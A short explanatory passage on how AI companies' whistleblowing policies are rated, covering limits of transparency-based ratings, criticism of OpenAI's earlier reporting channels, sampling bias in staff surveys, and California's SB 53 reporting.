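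AIWI warns that its ratings measure only how transparent a policy is. A company could get a high rating for publishing a bad policy, though outsiders could then see what was wrong with it. For example, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the reporting channels in OpenAI's earlier policy ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company if an employee sued. It added that most OpenAI staff could lose their jobs and large future payouts at any time, so a general promise of protection might not reassure them.

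Neither the institute nor AIWI bases its ratings on a survey of laboratory staff, which would be better evidence of how the channels work. Such a survey would need a careful sample. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its reporting channel. If 60 of those 100 answer and one in five of the others do, the survey will show 25 per cent distrust when the true figure is 10. If instead most of the 100 fear that the company will identify them and only five answer, the survey will show about 3 per cent. An outside organisation could reduce both errors by choosing employees at random, keeping their names from the company and publishing how many declined to answer.

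From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. The totals will not include reports that stayed inside a company. A low number could mean that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.
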